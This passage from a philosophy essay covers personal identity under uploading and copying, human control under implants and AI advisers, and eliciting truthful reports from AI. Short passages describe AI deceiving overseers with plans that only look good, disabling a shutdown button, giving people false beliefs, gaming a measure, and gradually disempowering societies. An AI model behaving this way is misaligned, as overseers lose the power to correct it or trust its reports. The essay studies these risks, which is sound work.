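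Philosophers usually make this point with a surgical example. Surgeons sometimes remove half of the brain in children with severe epilepsy, and the children live, so a person can apparently survive with one hemisphere. If surgeons could put each of Ruth's hemispheres into a different empty head, both patients would be continuous with her, and the same contradiction would arise.

The most common way to avoid the contradiction is to add the condition that a later person is Ruth only if nobody else at that time is also continuous with her. On this non-branching view, fission ends Ruth's life and two new people begin. But the condition has strange results. Ruth would live if the surgeons destroyed one hemisphere and die if they saved both. In the emulation case, a technician could end her life by starting a second copy, without touching the machine she was running on.

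Parfit accepted that neither copy would be Ruth, but he concluded that this kind of "death" was nothing to fear, because her relation to each copy contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. He thought that if making one copy would be a success, making a second could not turn it into a failure. On his view, someone who paid to have the second copy destroyed in order to stay alive would be mistaken about what is worth wanting.

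On Lewis's account, there were two people all along. They shared every stage until Tuesday and then diverged. The course notes *Survival and Identity* explain how Lewis could still say that only one person lay in Ruth's hospital bed. He counted people who share a stage at a given time as one person at that time, so the count is one before the split and two after it.

Parfit replied with a case in which one of the two dies soon after the split and the other lives for decades. Before the split, they shared a single stage, which included an ordinary wish to survive. The long-lived person got what that wish was for, but it is much less clear that the short-lived one did. Lewis answered that the two did all their thinking together before the split, so they could not have had separate wishes and could only want at least one of them to survive. This is consistent, but most people want more than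 that when they want to live, so Lewis arguably gave up some of what he was trying to protect.

His account also makes the number of people present now depend on what happens later. Someone who knew the position of every atom in Ruth's hospital room on Monday could not tell how many people were sharing her bed without knowing what the technician would do on Tuesday.

Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that people can be uploaded only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel, that can have many instances. He thinks Chalmers's defence of uploading fails because it treats the mind as one particular thing. If Goldwater is right about what uploading requires, an optimist could say that Ruth-1 and Ruth-2 are both instances of Ruth, and that deleting one doesn't destroy her, just as burning a paperback doesn't destroy the novel, though this might not comfort Ruth-2 if she were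 about to be deleted.

### Two people joined into one mind

Fusion reverses the problem. Suppose Ruth and her husband Sam are both uploads who never want to be parted, and they ask the company to combine them into one mind with both sets of memories. The new mind is continuous with each of them, but it cannot be identical to both, because Ruth and Sam were two people. If the non-branching condition also applies to fusion, the new mind is neither of them, and both have stopped existing.

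In 1971 Parfit discussed how two people's characters might combine if they merged. Compatible traits could coexist. Opposed desires would cancel out if they were equally strong; otherwise the stronger would survive in a weaker form. He thought only very self-satisfied people would regard such changes as death, since many of us would welcome some of them. But he had reasonably well-matched partners in mind. If Ruth merged with ten thousand strangers, each of her wishes would count for almost nothing in the result, and relation R would hold only to a very slight degree. No particular number of strangers marks the point at which she is lost, and Parfit's view doesn't require one.

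Lewis would treat fusion like two roads that join. Ruth and Sam both still exist and now share all their stages, although anyone counting the people present would get one. On his account, then, nobody dies in a merger. The same is true of the ten thousand strangers, provided the psychological links are strong enough.

The animalist's answer depends on how the merger is done. If surgeons join two living brains with a cable, there are still two human animals, each with its own heart and lungs, so on Olson's view there are two people even if they have only one stream of thought. Conversely, some philosophers have argued that two people might share one body after surgeons cut the main connection between a patient's brain hemispheres. If there can be either more or fewer streams of consciousness than bodies, observers can disagree about how many people are present even when every body is in plain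 view.

### A paused emulation

Suppose instead that the company runs short of money, saves Ruth to a disk and switches off the computer. The file has no heartbeat or breath, and nobody is thinking. But it contains everything needed to resume Ruth's thoughts mid-sentence.

Chalmers discusses the related case of a frozen brain. If technicians could one day revive it, he thinks it would be natural to compare the result to a person waking from a long coma. If they instead scanned it and ran the scan, whether we should say the person had survived would depend on our view of uploading in general. A paused upload has already gone through the scan, so someone who accepts that the running program was Ruth has good reason to accept that she will be back when it restarts.

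It is harder to say what she is in the meantime. Defenders of the psychological view adjusted it so that people still exist in dreamless sleep, when they have beliefs but no experiences. Perhaps the file has beliefs in the same way. But a sleeping brain is active and will wake by itself, whereas the file is more like a detailed description of someone. One could also say that Ruth has stopped existing for now, as a watch arguably does while it is in pieces.

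The doctors' distinction between irreversible and permanent loss causes the same trouble here as it did with stopped hearts. Storing someone is reversible as long as the disk is readable. If permanent loss is enough for death, one of two identical disks could hold a dead woman because the company has forgotten that disk and will never run it. This matters to anyone who wants an AI to keep people alive, because if stored people count as alive, an AI could protect everyone from disease and accident by storing them and never running them again.

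Backups raise a similar problem while the original is still alive. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) imagines a climber who makes copies of himself before a dangerous trip, returns safely and finds them an expensive nuisance. Deleting them might be murder, something more like suicide, or neither. It seems to matter whether a copy has ever run, because one that has been awake for a week has experiences that nobody else will remember, while one that has never run would lose only the chance to start.

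### One procedure described in two ways

Williams (1970) showed in *The Self and the Future* that people's reactions can be an unreliable guide to choosing between these accounts.

In his first story, two people, A and B, enter a machine. Afterwards the person with B's body has A's memories and character, and the person with A's body has B's. The experimenter announces beforehand that one of the two resulting people will receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured. Most readers say that A, if purely selfish, should want the money to go to the person with B's body, who will remember having been A. In teaching notes on the paper, deRosset (2025) sets out the inference. A can rationally hope for this for his own sake only if he will be the person in B's body. The hope is rational, so A will be that person.

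Williams then tells another story. Someone who has you in his power says that he will torture you tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that before the torture he will make you forget this conversation. Then he says that he will also wipe all your other memories, and that he will give you somebody else's character and memories, first a fictional person's and then a real person's. Each step seems to give you something more to dread and no reason to stop dreading the pain. This suggests that you stay with your body, however much he alters your memories and character.

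Yet the procedure is the same as in the first story, as the course page for Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023) notes. The second telling leaves out the other body, in which somebody will wake up with your memories, and calls the victim "you" throughout. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, describes the difference as one of point of view. The case favours psychological continuity when imagined from outside and the body when imagined from within.

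The word "you" begs the question, but so does the arrangement of the first story, which leads us to follow the memories from one body to the other. A neutral description would have to avoid both, and it might then provoke no clear reaction. This is a problem if we hope that an AI could describe a strange future in detail and let people say whether they would survive in it. Even if every sentence of the description were true, the AI's choice of whom to call "you" could largely determine their answer.

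### What philosophers and others answer

In late 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 academic philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, to take a survey, and 1,785 completed it (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). One question was whether uploading, described as replacing the brain with a digital emulation, is survival or death. Of the roughly one thousand who answered, 27.5% accepted or leaned towards survival and 54.2% towards death. The rest gave other answers, such as that there is no fact of the matter.

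Philosophers were more evenly divided about the teletransporter, the kind of machine in Parfit's Mars example. On that question, 35.2% chose survival and 40.1% chose death. Both uploading and teletransportation use a scan that destroys the original, so doubts about whether a computer can be conscious may explain some of the difference between the two results, although the survey did not collect respondents' reasons.

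The psychological view was the most popular theory of personal identity, with 43.7% support, against 19.1% for the biological view and 14.9% for the view that identity is a further fact. If those who answered the uploading question were typical, more than a third of the philosophers who favour the psychological view do not think an upload would survive, even if everyone who chose survival holds that view. So agreeing on a theory would not settle whether an upload survives. But those who answered may not be typical, because Bourget and Chalmers put the uploading question to a random sixth of the respondents, and most of the other answers came from people who chose to take extra questions.

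In an earlier survey of 931 philosophers, conducted in 2009, respondents' views on whether a person survives teletransportation were closely related to their theories of personal identity. Chalmers reports that supporters of a psychological view favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while supporters of a biological view favoured death by 70% to 12%. Overall, survival was ahead by 38% to 31%. The 2020 survey covered many more departments and treated missing answers differently, so comparing the two does not show that philosophers have become more pessimistic.

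Philosophers are a small and unusual group. In a series of studies published in 2018, Sara Weaver and John Turri found that ordinary people consistently judged that the same person existed in two places at once. Taken literally, this is the contradiction that the argument about Ruth-1 and Ruth-2 is meant to rule out. The participants may have meant "the same person" in the looser sense that friends use when talking about someone who has had a stroke. Or they may never have relied on the rule that one person can be in only one place at a time, since nothing in their lives had tested it.

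### Could anyone make such a copy?

Nobody has emulated the whole brain of a human or any other mammal. Scientists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a worm's 302 neurons in 1986. In 2024 a large collaboration completed one for an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A computer model based on it correctly predicted some of the neurons that respond to sugar and control feeding, though it treated neurons as simple, nearly uniform units. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and a wiring diagram does not show everything that determines how they act or how they change as a person learns. Chalmers noted in his paper that no technique for scanning a living brain in enough detail without damaging it was on the horizon, and none exists now.

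These are engineering difficulties that might be solved in time, but Aaronson, a computer scientist, asks whether physics sets a permanent limit. The no-cloning theorem in quantum mechanics rules out exactly copying an unknown quantum state. Aaronson doubts that the brain is a quantum computer and thinks it stores information in the ordinary, copyable way. But tiny events in the brain might still affect what a person does. If so, nobody could learn enough about a brain to copy it exactly without destroying the original. Aaronson calls this an unsolved scientific question and says known physics is consistent with either answer.

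He cares about the answer partly because perfect copies would make it hard to say what anyone should expect to happen next. In a puzzle he adapts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an experimenter anaesthetises you and tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she wakes you in a white room. If it lands heads, she makes a thousand copies of you and wakes one in a white room and 999 in blue rooms. You wake and see white walls. If you thought heads and tails equally likely before you saw the walls, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, now makes tails a thousand times as likely as heads. You can avoid this conclusion by giving heads more weight from the start because it produces more copies of you, but then, before you open your eyes, you must believe at odds of a thousand to one that a fair coin landed heads.

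A predictor that could forecast every room, coat of paint and waking thought in this experiment would still need an answer to who "you" would be in order to predict which room you would wake up in.

Aaronson warns against treating such puzzles as evidence that minds cannot be copied, because copying could be possible even if it raises hard philosophical problems. Proof that exact copying is impossible would remove some of the puzzles, including those that depend on two beings having exactly the same evidence. It would help Ruth's family less, because psychological continuity does not require exactness. Nobody is an exact copy of the person she was yesterday. If the upload remembered Ruth's life as well as she did and her own children could not tell the two apart, the family would still have to decide whether to hold a funeral.

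## When is a changed or machine-assisted person still in control?

Even if Ruth's family agreed that her upload was Ruth, they might wonder whether she was still in control of her life, because the company could adjust her mood, edit her wishes or pause her at any time. The plan that narrow elicitation serves relies on each person to choose who will judge the future next, so it needs people to stay in control as well as alive.

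A woman who sells her house today usually understands the sale, could refuse to sign, has her own reasons for moving, and isn't being manipulated. Lawyers have names for the exceptions, such as incapacity, duress and undue influence. Because the four conditions normally hold together, it rarely matters which of them "in control" refers to. Enhancement, implants, AI advisers and copying would make it common for a person to meet some of these conditions but not others.

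| Case | Understands the choice | Can change the outcome | Acts on her own reasons | Nobody steers her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman selling her house | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enhanced woman whose earlier self would object | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes |
| Patient whose implant adjusts her mood | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| Minister who approves every proposal of an AI she cannot check | No | ? | Yes | ? |
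| One of many copies who all vote alike | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes |

A question mark means that someone who knew all the facts could still be unsure.

### Values the earlier self would reject

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who expects to inherit large estates. He wants the peasants to have the land, but he fears that his ideals will fade with age. So he signs a document that gives the land away, which he can cancel only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age, he asks her to consent. She must either overrule a sane man who knows what he wants or break her word to the young man she married.

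Cognitive enhancement could produce the same conflict in a week. Suppose a treatment greatly improves a woman's memory and reasoning, and she then drops her oldest friends because they bore her. Her earlier self would have been horrified, but she now understands more and can argue for her decision better than her earlier self could have argued against it. She may have outgrown those friendships, or the treatment may have dulled her affection while making her better at justifying the loss.

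She can still be in control even if her earlier self would not have approved of the change. The young nobleman would not have approved of becoming a landlord, but hardly anyone would conclude that the older man has lost control of himself. Her earlier self's approval would not prove that she is in control either, since a manipulator could first have persuaded her to want the change.

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) has already raised such questions in hospitals. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain, and a device under the skin sends electrical pulses through them, most often to relieve the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Pugh (2020) notes in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* that some patients have become hypersexual and others apathetic. In experimental psychiatric treatment, doctors may change a patient's mood or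 disposition on purpose.

*Becoming more oneself?* summarises a study in which Pham and colleagues tested 40 Parkinson's patients before surgery and again three months after it. The patients had become more impulsive and less persistent when tired or frustrated. Close relatives also said the patients thought less about consequences before acting, but the patients rated themselves as unchanged in this respect. If the relatives were right, the patients had started to make decisions differently without noticing, and asking them whether they were still in control would not have revealed the change. The treatment may not explain the whole difference, though. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, list the lack of randomised trials among the general weaknesses of this research.

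Other patients feel that stimulation made them themselves again. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* reports 21 interviews with six patients and five caregivers, held before the operation and nine months after stimulation began. Patients who benefited felt reconnected with the person they had been before the illness, though still far from the person they wanted to be. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* describes a similar study of 11 patient-caregiver pairs. Some of these patients also recovered their earlier selves, but patients and caregivers seemed largely unaware that personality change was a risk.

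Each of these patients had at least two earlier selves, the ill one who signed the consent form and the well one they were glad to recover. Anyone who wants the earlier self to judge the later one has to choose which earlier self to use.

The evidence on how deep brain stimulation changes patients is thin. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* covers 77 publications, of which 65 are reviews, commentaries and similar pieces, ten are interview studies and only two are original articles with quantitative data. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, another review, notes that scholars do not agree on what personality is, so researchers may be measuring different things. Larger trials could show how often patients change and in what ways, but a doctor could not use them to decide what to do about a man who is cheerful and reckless at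 one setting, cautious and gloomy at another, and content with whichever setting he is on. Even if the man understands his situation at both settings, the doctor has to decide at which one to ask him what he wants.

### Implants that complete an intention

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine. Neuralink, co-founded by Elon Musk, implanted its first device in a patient in January 2024 and had 21 participants two years later, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relies on the company's figures. By November 2026 it had more than 30, and it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage test that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental.

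So far these implants have mostly restored control that people had lost. Tesla Mag reports that several paralysed participants could move a cursor about as well as an able-bodied person with a mouse, and that some typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of their ten fingers. A participant begins by trying to move his hand, but within minutes he stops thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where he wants.

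One participant said that a newer version of Neuralink's software "felt effortless" and that the cursor "just glided where I wanted it to go", according to The News' *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. Neuralink had trained the software on recordings from its participants. In one experiment, the company moved a model from one participant to another with 99% of the model's internal settings unchanged, and the model still outperformed the second participant's existing decoder. Someone else's brain activity had therefore shaped most of the software that moved the second participant's cursor. That seems harmless while the user can see where the cursor goes and pull it back. But the user could not tell from a feeling of effortlessness whether the software was following their intention or guessing it.

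The guess matters more as the machine does more of the work. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes a participant in Neuralink's speech trial who used his implant to give instructions to Grok, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a computer. He also tried software that detects when he means to speak. Until then, someone had to press a physical button to start and stop the decoding. Neuralink has tested these features on one person and has not published figures for their accuracy or reliability.

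The button was a nuisance for someone losing the use of his muscles, but it let him think a sentence without saying it. He now depends on the software to distinguish what he wants to say from what he is only thinking. Suppose a later version also finishes his sentences, and he reads each one, finds it reasonable and lets it stand. People already accept suggestions on their phones this way without thinking they have lost control of their messages. But he may have had no definite sentence in mind until the device supplied one, and then even a complete record of his brain activity might not show whether the words were his.

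### Approving what nobody can check

The minister in the table has ordinary human values and no implant. She can reject any proposal, but she can't tell a good one from a bad one, so she approves them all. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole societies could end up in her position without any AI disobeying.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep economies, states and cultures roughly in line with what they want. People act deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence simply because these systems need them. Wages make up about 60% of US economic output and consumer spending about 70%, so firms have to pay people and make things they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of states that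 live on oil revenue, which are less responsive to their citizens because they need them less.

If AI could do nearly all this work better and more cheaply, firms and states that kept people in charge would fall behind those that didn't. Elections might continue, and politicians would still sign the laws, but AI systems would advise them on what to pass, write the text and explain existing law. Any official who wanted to check the advice might need another AI to do it.

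Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay comfortable, or even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a healthy state may not restrain a misaligned economy, because the economy also influences the state. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income could also create a new weakness, because citizens would depend on the government for everything while it no longer depended on them for revenue.

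Today a large part of the population could bring a government down by refusing to work, pay taxes or fight, even though few voters read the laws and a single vote almost never decides an election. In the scenario, everyone refusing together might make no difference. People would therefore mainly lose a collective power. An AI that checked on them one at a time could miss this loss, because each person's ability to change the outcome was tiny to begin with.

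*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms behind this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This matters because a pause or an obvious crisis would give people a chance to change course while institutions still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues offer reasons why people might fail to coordinate, but these rest largely on historical comparisons. The oil states show that the pressure is real, but not how fast it would work or whether a society that had been warned would give in to it.

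*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the idea as a flowchart in which AI becomes capable, firms adopt it widely, people lose their jobs, and they eventually cannot pay for basic needs. Governments could watch for each of these steps. But the flowchart leads only to absolute disempowerment, so watching for its steps would miss a population that is rich but has no influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. A company whose directors sign every proposal from an AI could report that share as either zero or 100%, depending on whether it treats the directors or the AI as the main decision-maker.

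The minister's signature may still have some effect. If the AI predicts what she would reject and leaves it out, her veto shapes every proposal even though she never uses it. But an AI that learns what she will approve could come to offer plans that only look good to her, like the SmartVault plans that leave a diamond on the screen. ELK would help because a truthful reporter could tell her plain facts she understands, such as that a bill would close her district's hospital. She would still depend on the AI to show her the right bills, and she would have to know which questions to ask about them.

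### Elections among copies

Voting assumes that each voter is one person and that new voters take years to produce. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that if software minds could multiply as fast as someone could supply computers, they could become an enormous majority and, under ordinary democratic rules, take control of public spending and property law.

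Suppose a town of 1,000 voters is deciding whether to sell its park. Ruth, now an upload, is one of 400 in favour, and 600 are against. Before the vote she starts 250 copies of herself, who all agree with her.

| Rule | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 400 | 600 | Park kept |
| After copying, one vote each | 650 | 600 | Park sold |
| After copying, Ruth and her copies share one vote | 400 | 600 | Park kept |

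Shulman and Bostrom think that if humans could duplicate themselves, they would change their constitutions to stop "voting-clones" from deciding elections. For example, copies might have to share their creator's vote. Shulman and Bostrom accept the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have equal moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They argue that if a limit would be fair for humans who could copy themselves, a similar limit may be fair for digital minds.

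The shared vote looks reasonable on the day of the copying. Ten years later, one copy is a nurse who opposes the sale and another has stopped speaking to her. Each is an adult with her own life, but she has only 1/251 of a vote, about 0.4% of what her neighbour has. If all 400 supporters had made 250 copies each, their side would have 100,400 people sharing 400 votes, and the other 600 people, less than 0.6% of the population, would outvote them. No fact about the copies determines exactly when each has become different enough to deserve a full vote.

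Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person again. Answering that question would not settle the election, because even if all 250 copies were clearly new people, the town could object that Ruth had created a majority in an afternoon. Parents who have ten children gain no such advantage, because the children take eighteen years to reach voting age and then vote as they please.

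It is also unclear who controls the result. Ruth has no power over anyone, and each copy understands the question, has her own reasons and takes no orders. No copy could change the outcome alone, since the vote would still be 649 to 601 if one switched sides. But the decision depends on how Ruth thinks, because the copies all reason alike and an argument that convinced one would probably convince the rest.

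Shulman and Bostrom suggest protecting humans once they are outnumbered by creating a voting majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold human rights and privileges. These minds would sincerely support the arrangement because their designers had made them that way. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether something is wrong with engineering consent so precisely. They compare it with parents trying to pass on their values to their children, and note that people would be more uneasy if parents used genetic engineering to do so.

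The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper conflates one being whose interests outweigh a human's with many beings whose interests do so only because of their numbers. Only the numbers matter in elections, so the voting problem would arise even if no copy had greater needs or abilities than Ruth. A reply to later proposals by the same two authors, *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, goes further and argues that they adapt the language of human rights without noticing that the whole ontology behind it will not survive such changes. If so, "voter" has broken down much as "alive" did and fractional votes are only a patch, though the town would still need some way to decide about the park.

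### Can a number stand in for control?

An AI could work with these cases more easily if "in control" had a measurable substitute. The usual candidate, known as empowerment, is the greatest amount of information that a person's actions could carry about what happens next. If every action has a definite result, this comes to

empowerment = log₂(number of different courses of events the person can bring about).

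Someone who can bring about any of eight outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment. *AvE* (2020) applied an approximation of this measure to an assistant that helped people with a simulated remote-control task. Empowerment seems to have some connection with how people feel. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more empowerment.

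But empowerment also counts outcomes that nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant blocks all four goals and gives her a board of seven useless switches. At each step she can flip one switch or none, which makes 8³ = 512 possible courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment. Another assistant lets her reach any of the goals at any step. She can then bring about only 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 courses of events, including the one in which she reaches no goal, or about 3.7 bits. An AI that maximised her empowerment would therefore block her goals and give her the switches.

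How well an observer could infer her goal from events also fails as a measure of her control. Suppose she has two possible goals and a device that delivers the one she wants 90% of the time. If someone swaps the connections, she gets the other one 90% of the time and never the one she wants. An observer who knew about the swap could infer her goal equally well in both cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate a score of 0.9 bits for both.

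Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid both mistakes by counting goals. For each possible goal *g*, they take the probability *C_g* that a person would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her power is then

*I* = log₂ Σ *C_g*^ζ,

where ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable success counts for more; they suggest 2. If she can be sure of reaching either of two goals, she has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. An even chance at each of four goals gives her only log₂(4 × ¼) = 0. The useless switches and the swapped device add nothing to her power, because they never get her what she wants.

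This is a good measure of whether she can change the outcome. It also covers part of her understanding, because it uses a model of how people actually choose, including their mistakes. An AI that maximised it would therefore not offer her an endless menu, though the menu might still be longer than she would like. If she is about 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular wrong one, Heitzig and Potham's formula with ζ = 2 gives her a menu of about 19 options. Her chance of picking the right one would then be 20/(20 + 18), or 53%.

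The measure leaves out whether her reasons are her own. Heitzig and Potham keep their AI from forming beliefs about what any person wants, because people's goals change and are hard to identify. An implant that gave her new desires wouldn't change her score if she could still reach as many goals. The measure doesn't rule out steering people either. Heitzig and Potham expect that their AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach more goals, and that it would usually disable a button for destroying it, since losing its help would permanently reduce human power.

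Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest monitoring how much power users keep by recording how often people get what they are trying to get and comparing that with how often they would get it by chance. They do not claim that any of these measures would be a safe goal for an AI, and they advise against training an AI on the result, because it could learn to improve the measurement instead of users' power. The result also depends on which goals someone chooses to list.

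Someone must also decide whom to count. Heitzig and Potham combine individual scores, giving most weight to the least powerful. For *n* people with equal power *I*, the total is ξ*I* − log₂ *n*, where ξ sets how strongly the AI avoids inequality. Doubling the population lowers the total by one bit if nobody's own power changes. This would give an AI that maximised the total a reason to stop Ruth from copying herself, but only if her copies counted as people.

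## Can questions about how things came about replace questions about what they are?

An AI might not have to decide whether Ruth's copies count as people if it could report how they came to exist. Christiano and colleagues recommend asking how things came about in hard cases generally. Suppose a powerful AI is looking after people, and the cameras show them healthy and getting on with their lives. An overseer can ask why the screen shows these figures instead of asking whether they count as people.

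The ordinary explanation for the footage is that the AI gave people what they needed, they went on living, and working cameras recorded them. Christiano and colleagues list other histories that would produce the same footage. The data might not come from the camera, or the camera might be pointing at a film, human-shaped machines, or actors trained to look happy. The original people might still be there, but with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

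All these alternatives require someone to do extra work. A film could show anything, so it shows people going about their day only because someone took care to make it look that way. A man whose neurons are under outside control could behave in countless ways, and he behaves like himself only because someone is using the neurons to imitate him.

A reporter that solves ELK has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from others, but when the ordinary explanation is false, it does not have to describe what happened instead. Suppose a kidnapper has replaced a man with a double by means that no human understands. Christiano and colleagues would accept the answer that the resemblance is due to chance, but not the answer that he is the same man as yesterday, changed only as much as people usually change in a day.

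### A chair and a ship

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, while its overseers think in terms of lasting solid objects. One overseer asks whether the chair in front of her is the one she was sitting on a minute ago. If nobody has touched it, the AI ought to say yes, even if nothing in its ontology corresponds to a lasting chair. She thinks the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05 because it is the same chair.

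If someone removed the chair at 7:05 and put a look-alike in its place, the new one looks right because someone chose it to match. It would be plainly wrong to tell her that the old chair has been there all along and looks the same because nothing has happened to it. If someone instead replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, she might hesitate over whether to call it the same chair, but it would still be plainly wrong to tell her that nothing had happened to it.

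Christiano and colleagues also discuss the ship of Theseus, which looks the same after being rebuilt one plank at a time because people tend to choose parts that resemble the old ones. They want a reporter that can tell this apart from a ship nobody repaired and from a chance resemblance, but they don't much care whether it is the same ship.

The owner may care more than they do, for example if his insurance policy covers only the ship he bought. A court could use the repair records to settle his claim, but it would also have to decide which repairs an insurer should accept.

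### A strawberry made from atoms

Suppose someone asks an AI to create a strawberry from scratch and put it on a plate. Christiano and colleagues do not expect ELK to tell anyone whether the result is really a strawberry, because it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as one. They would instead ask where it came from. If the AI made it in a way people cannot understand, the best answer in human terms may be that the atoms came together by chance. Saying that someone picked it from a strawberry plant would be plainly wrong.

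The AI might avoid this by building a plant with the right DNA and picking the strawberry from that. It would then be unclear whether the plant was a strawberry plant, so the overseer would have to ask about its history too. An ordinary plant grew from a seed, which came from an earlier plant. If she keeps asking, she eventually reaches either a plant that was growing before the AI did anything strange or a step where something other than growth happened.

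Christiano and colleagues contrast this with training an AI to recognise the patterns of atoms that make up a strawberry. An AI rewarded for satisfying such a classifier could look for any object that passes, even if it isn't a strawberry. Asking how the object came about avoids this problem, because even a perfect imitation has a different history from a real strawberry. But it also excludes an artificial strawberry that is just as good to eat, even though someone who only wants dessert has no reason to care where it came from.

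### Tiny machines in Bob's brain

In another example, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. In fact, tiny machines in his brain led him to say it by influencing the electrical field in a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation. People do not expect to know why somebody says 7 instead of 4, so they already treat the detailed chemistry of neurons as noise. The machines' influence can count as noise too.

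Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". People can explain this answer by saying that Bob knows the capital and is being honest, even if they have no idea how his brain stores the fact. But if someone has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that works out the answer and makes him say it, it would be plainly wrong to say that he answered "Paris" because he learned it at school.

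So the method protects people only where they already have an explanation that could turn out to be false. Elsewhere, a clever plan can still be mistaken for noise. Christiano and colleagues do not even expect the AI to mention currently idle machines that fill someone's neurons and could influence when those neurons fire.

People can usually explain why they know the capital of France, but they often cannot explain a sudden wish to change careers or a loss of interest in an old friend. If tiny machines caused such a wish, a truthful reporter might attribute it to chance. This gap in explanation is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether people are in control.

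### When the concept rests on a false theory

Christiano and colleagues also consider overseers whose theory is wrong. These overseers believe that flu comes from miasma, the bad air that doctors once blamed for epidemics, while their AI knows about viruses. Ten people fall ill at a party, and the overseers think only miasma could explain so many cases at once. Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real produced the pattern that the overseers use the word to explain. If a bioterrorist had looked up the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, the AI should say that miasma was not the cause, even though the pattern would look the same.

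This is a generous way to interpret people with a bad theory, and it lets them learn something true. But it stops working when the things they associate with the word no longer occur together. Suppose the overseers think miasma rises from a rubbish heap, so they clear the heap and ask the AI whether the miasma has gone. The smell has gone, but the virus is still there. If the AI says yes, they will think they are safe, and if it says no, they will look for another heap. Explaining viruses would help them more, but narrow elicitation does not require the AI to do that.

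Christiano and colleagues say they would never treat a case about miasma as strong evidence against a proposed solution to ELK, because the overseers' theory is too poor to make one answer clearly correct. They think working out what the AI should say is a philosophical problem rather than a machine learning one.

"The same person" may have a similar problem. Many people believe that a soul makes them the same person from day to day. If they are mistaken, an AI could still truthfully tell them that the woman who woke up this morning is the one who went to bed, because a living brain with her memories underlies the pattern they have in mind. An upload would be more like the cleared heap, since it would keep the memories without the living brain.

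### Two uploads of Ruth

Suppose Ruth discusses uploading with her family, signs the forms, and has a company scan her brain and start the emulation. In a second version, an intruder abducts her, scans her brain against her will and starts the same program. In a third, nobody scans her, and a company uses her letters to train a program to talk like her. In all three versions, the program appears on a screen and says in Ruth's voice that it feels well.

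| How the program came about | Did Ruth agree? | Why does it know where she hid her spare key? | Is it Ruth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan at her request | Yes | The scan recorded her brain | ? |
| Scan after an abduction | No | The scan recorded her brain | ? |
| Imitation trained on her letters | No | She mentioned the key in a letter | Almost certainly not |

The two middle columns contain narrow questions whose answers don't depend on anyone's view of survival. An AI that answered them honestly could help its overseers reject any plan that involved the intruder or the imitation, even if the footage was identical. A commenter on *ARC's first technical report*, the forum post about the 2021 work, stresses that particular properties of a situation are ambiguous, rather than the situation as a whole. The commenter imagines one normal room and one crazy room, where questions about the normal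 room stay easy. In reality, the commenter warns, clear and unclear properties will be much more mixed up. In Ruth's case, for example, it can be obvious that someone abducted her but unclear whether she is still alive.

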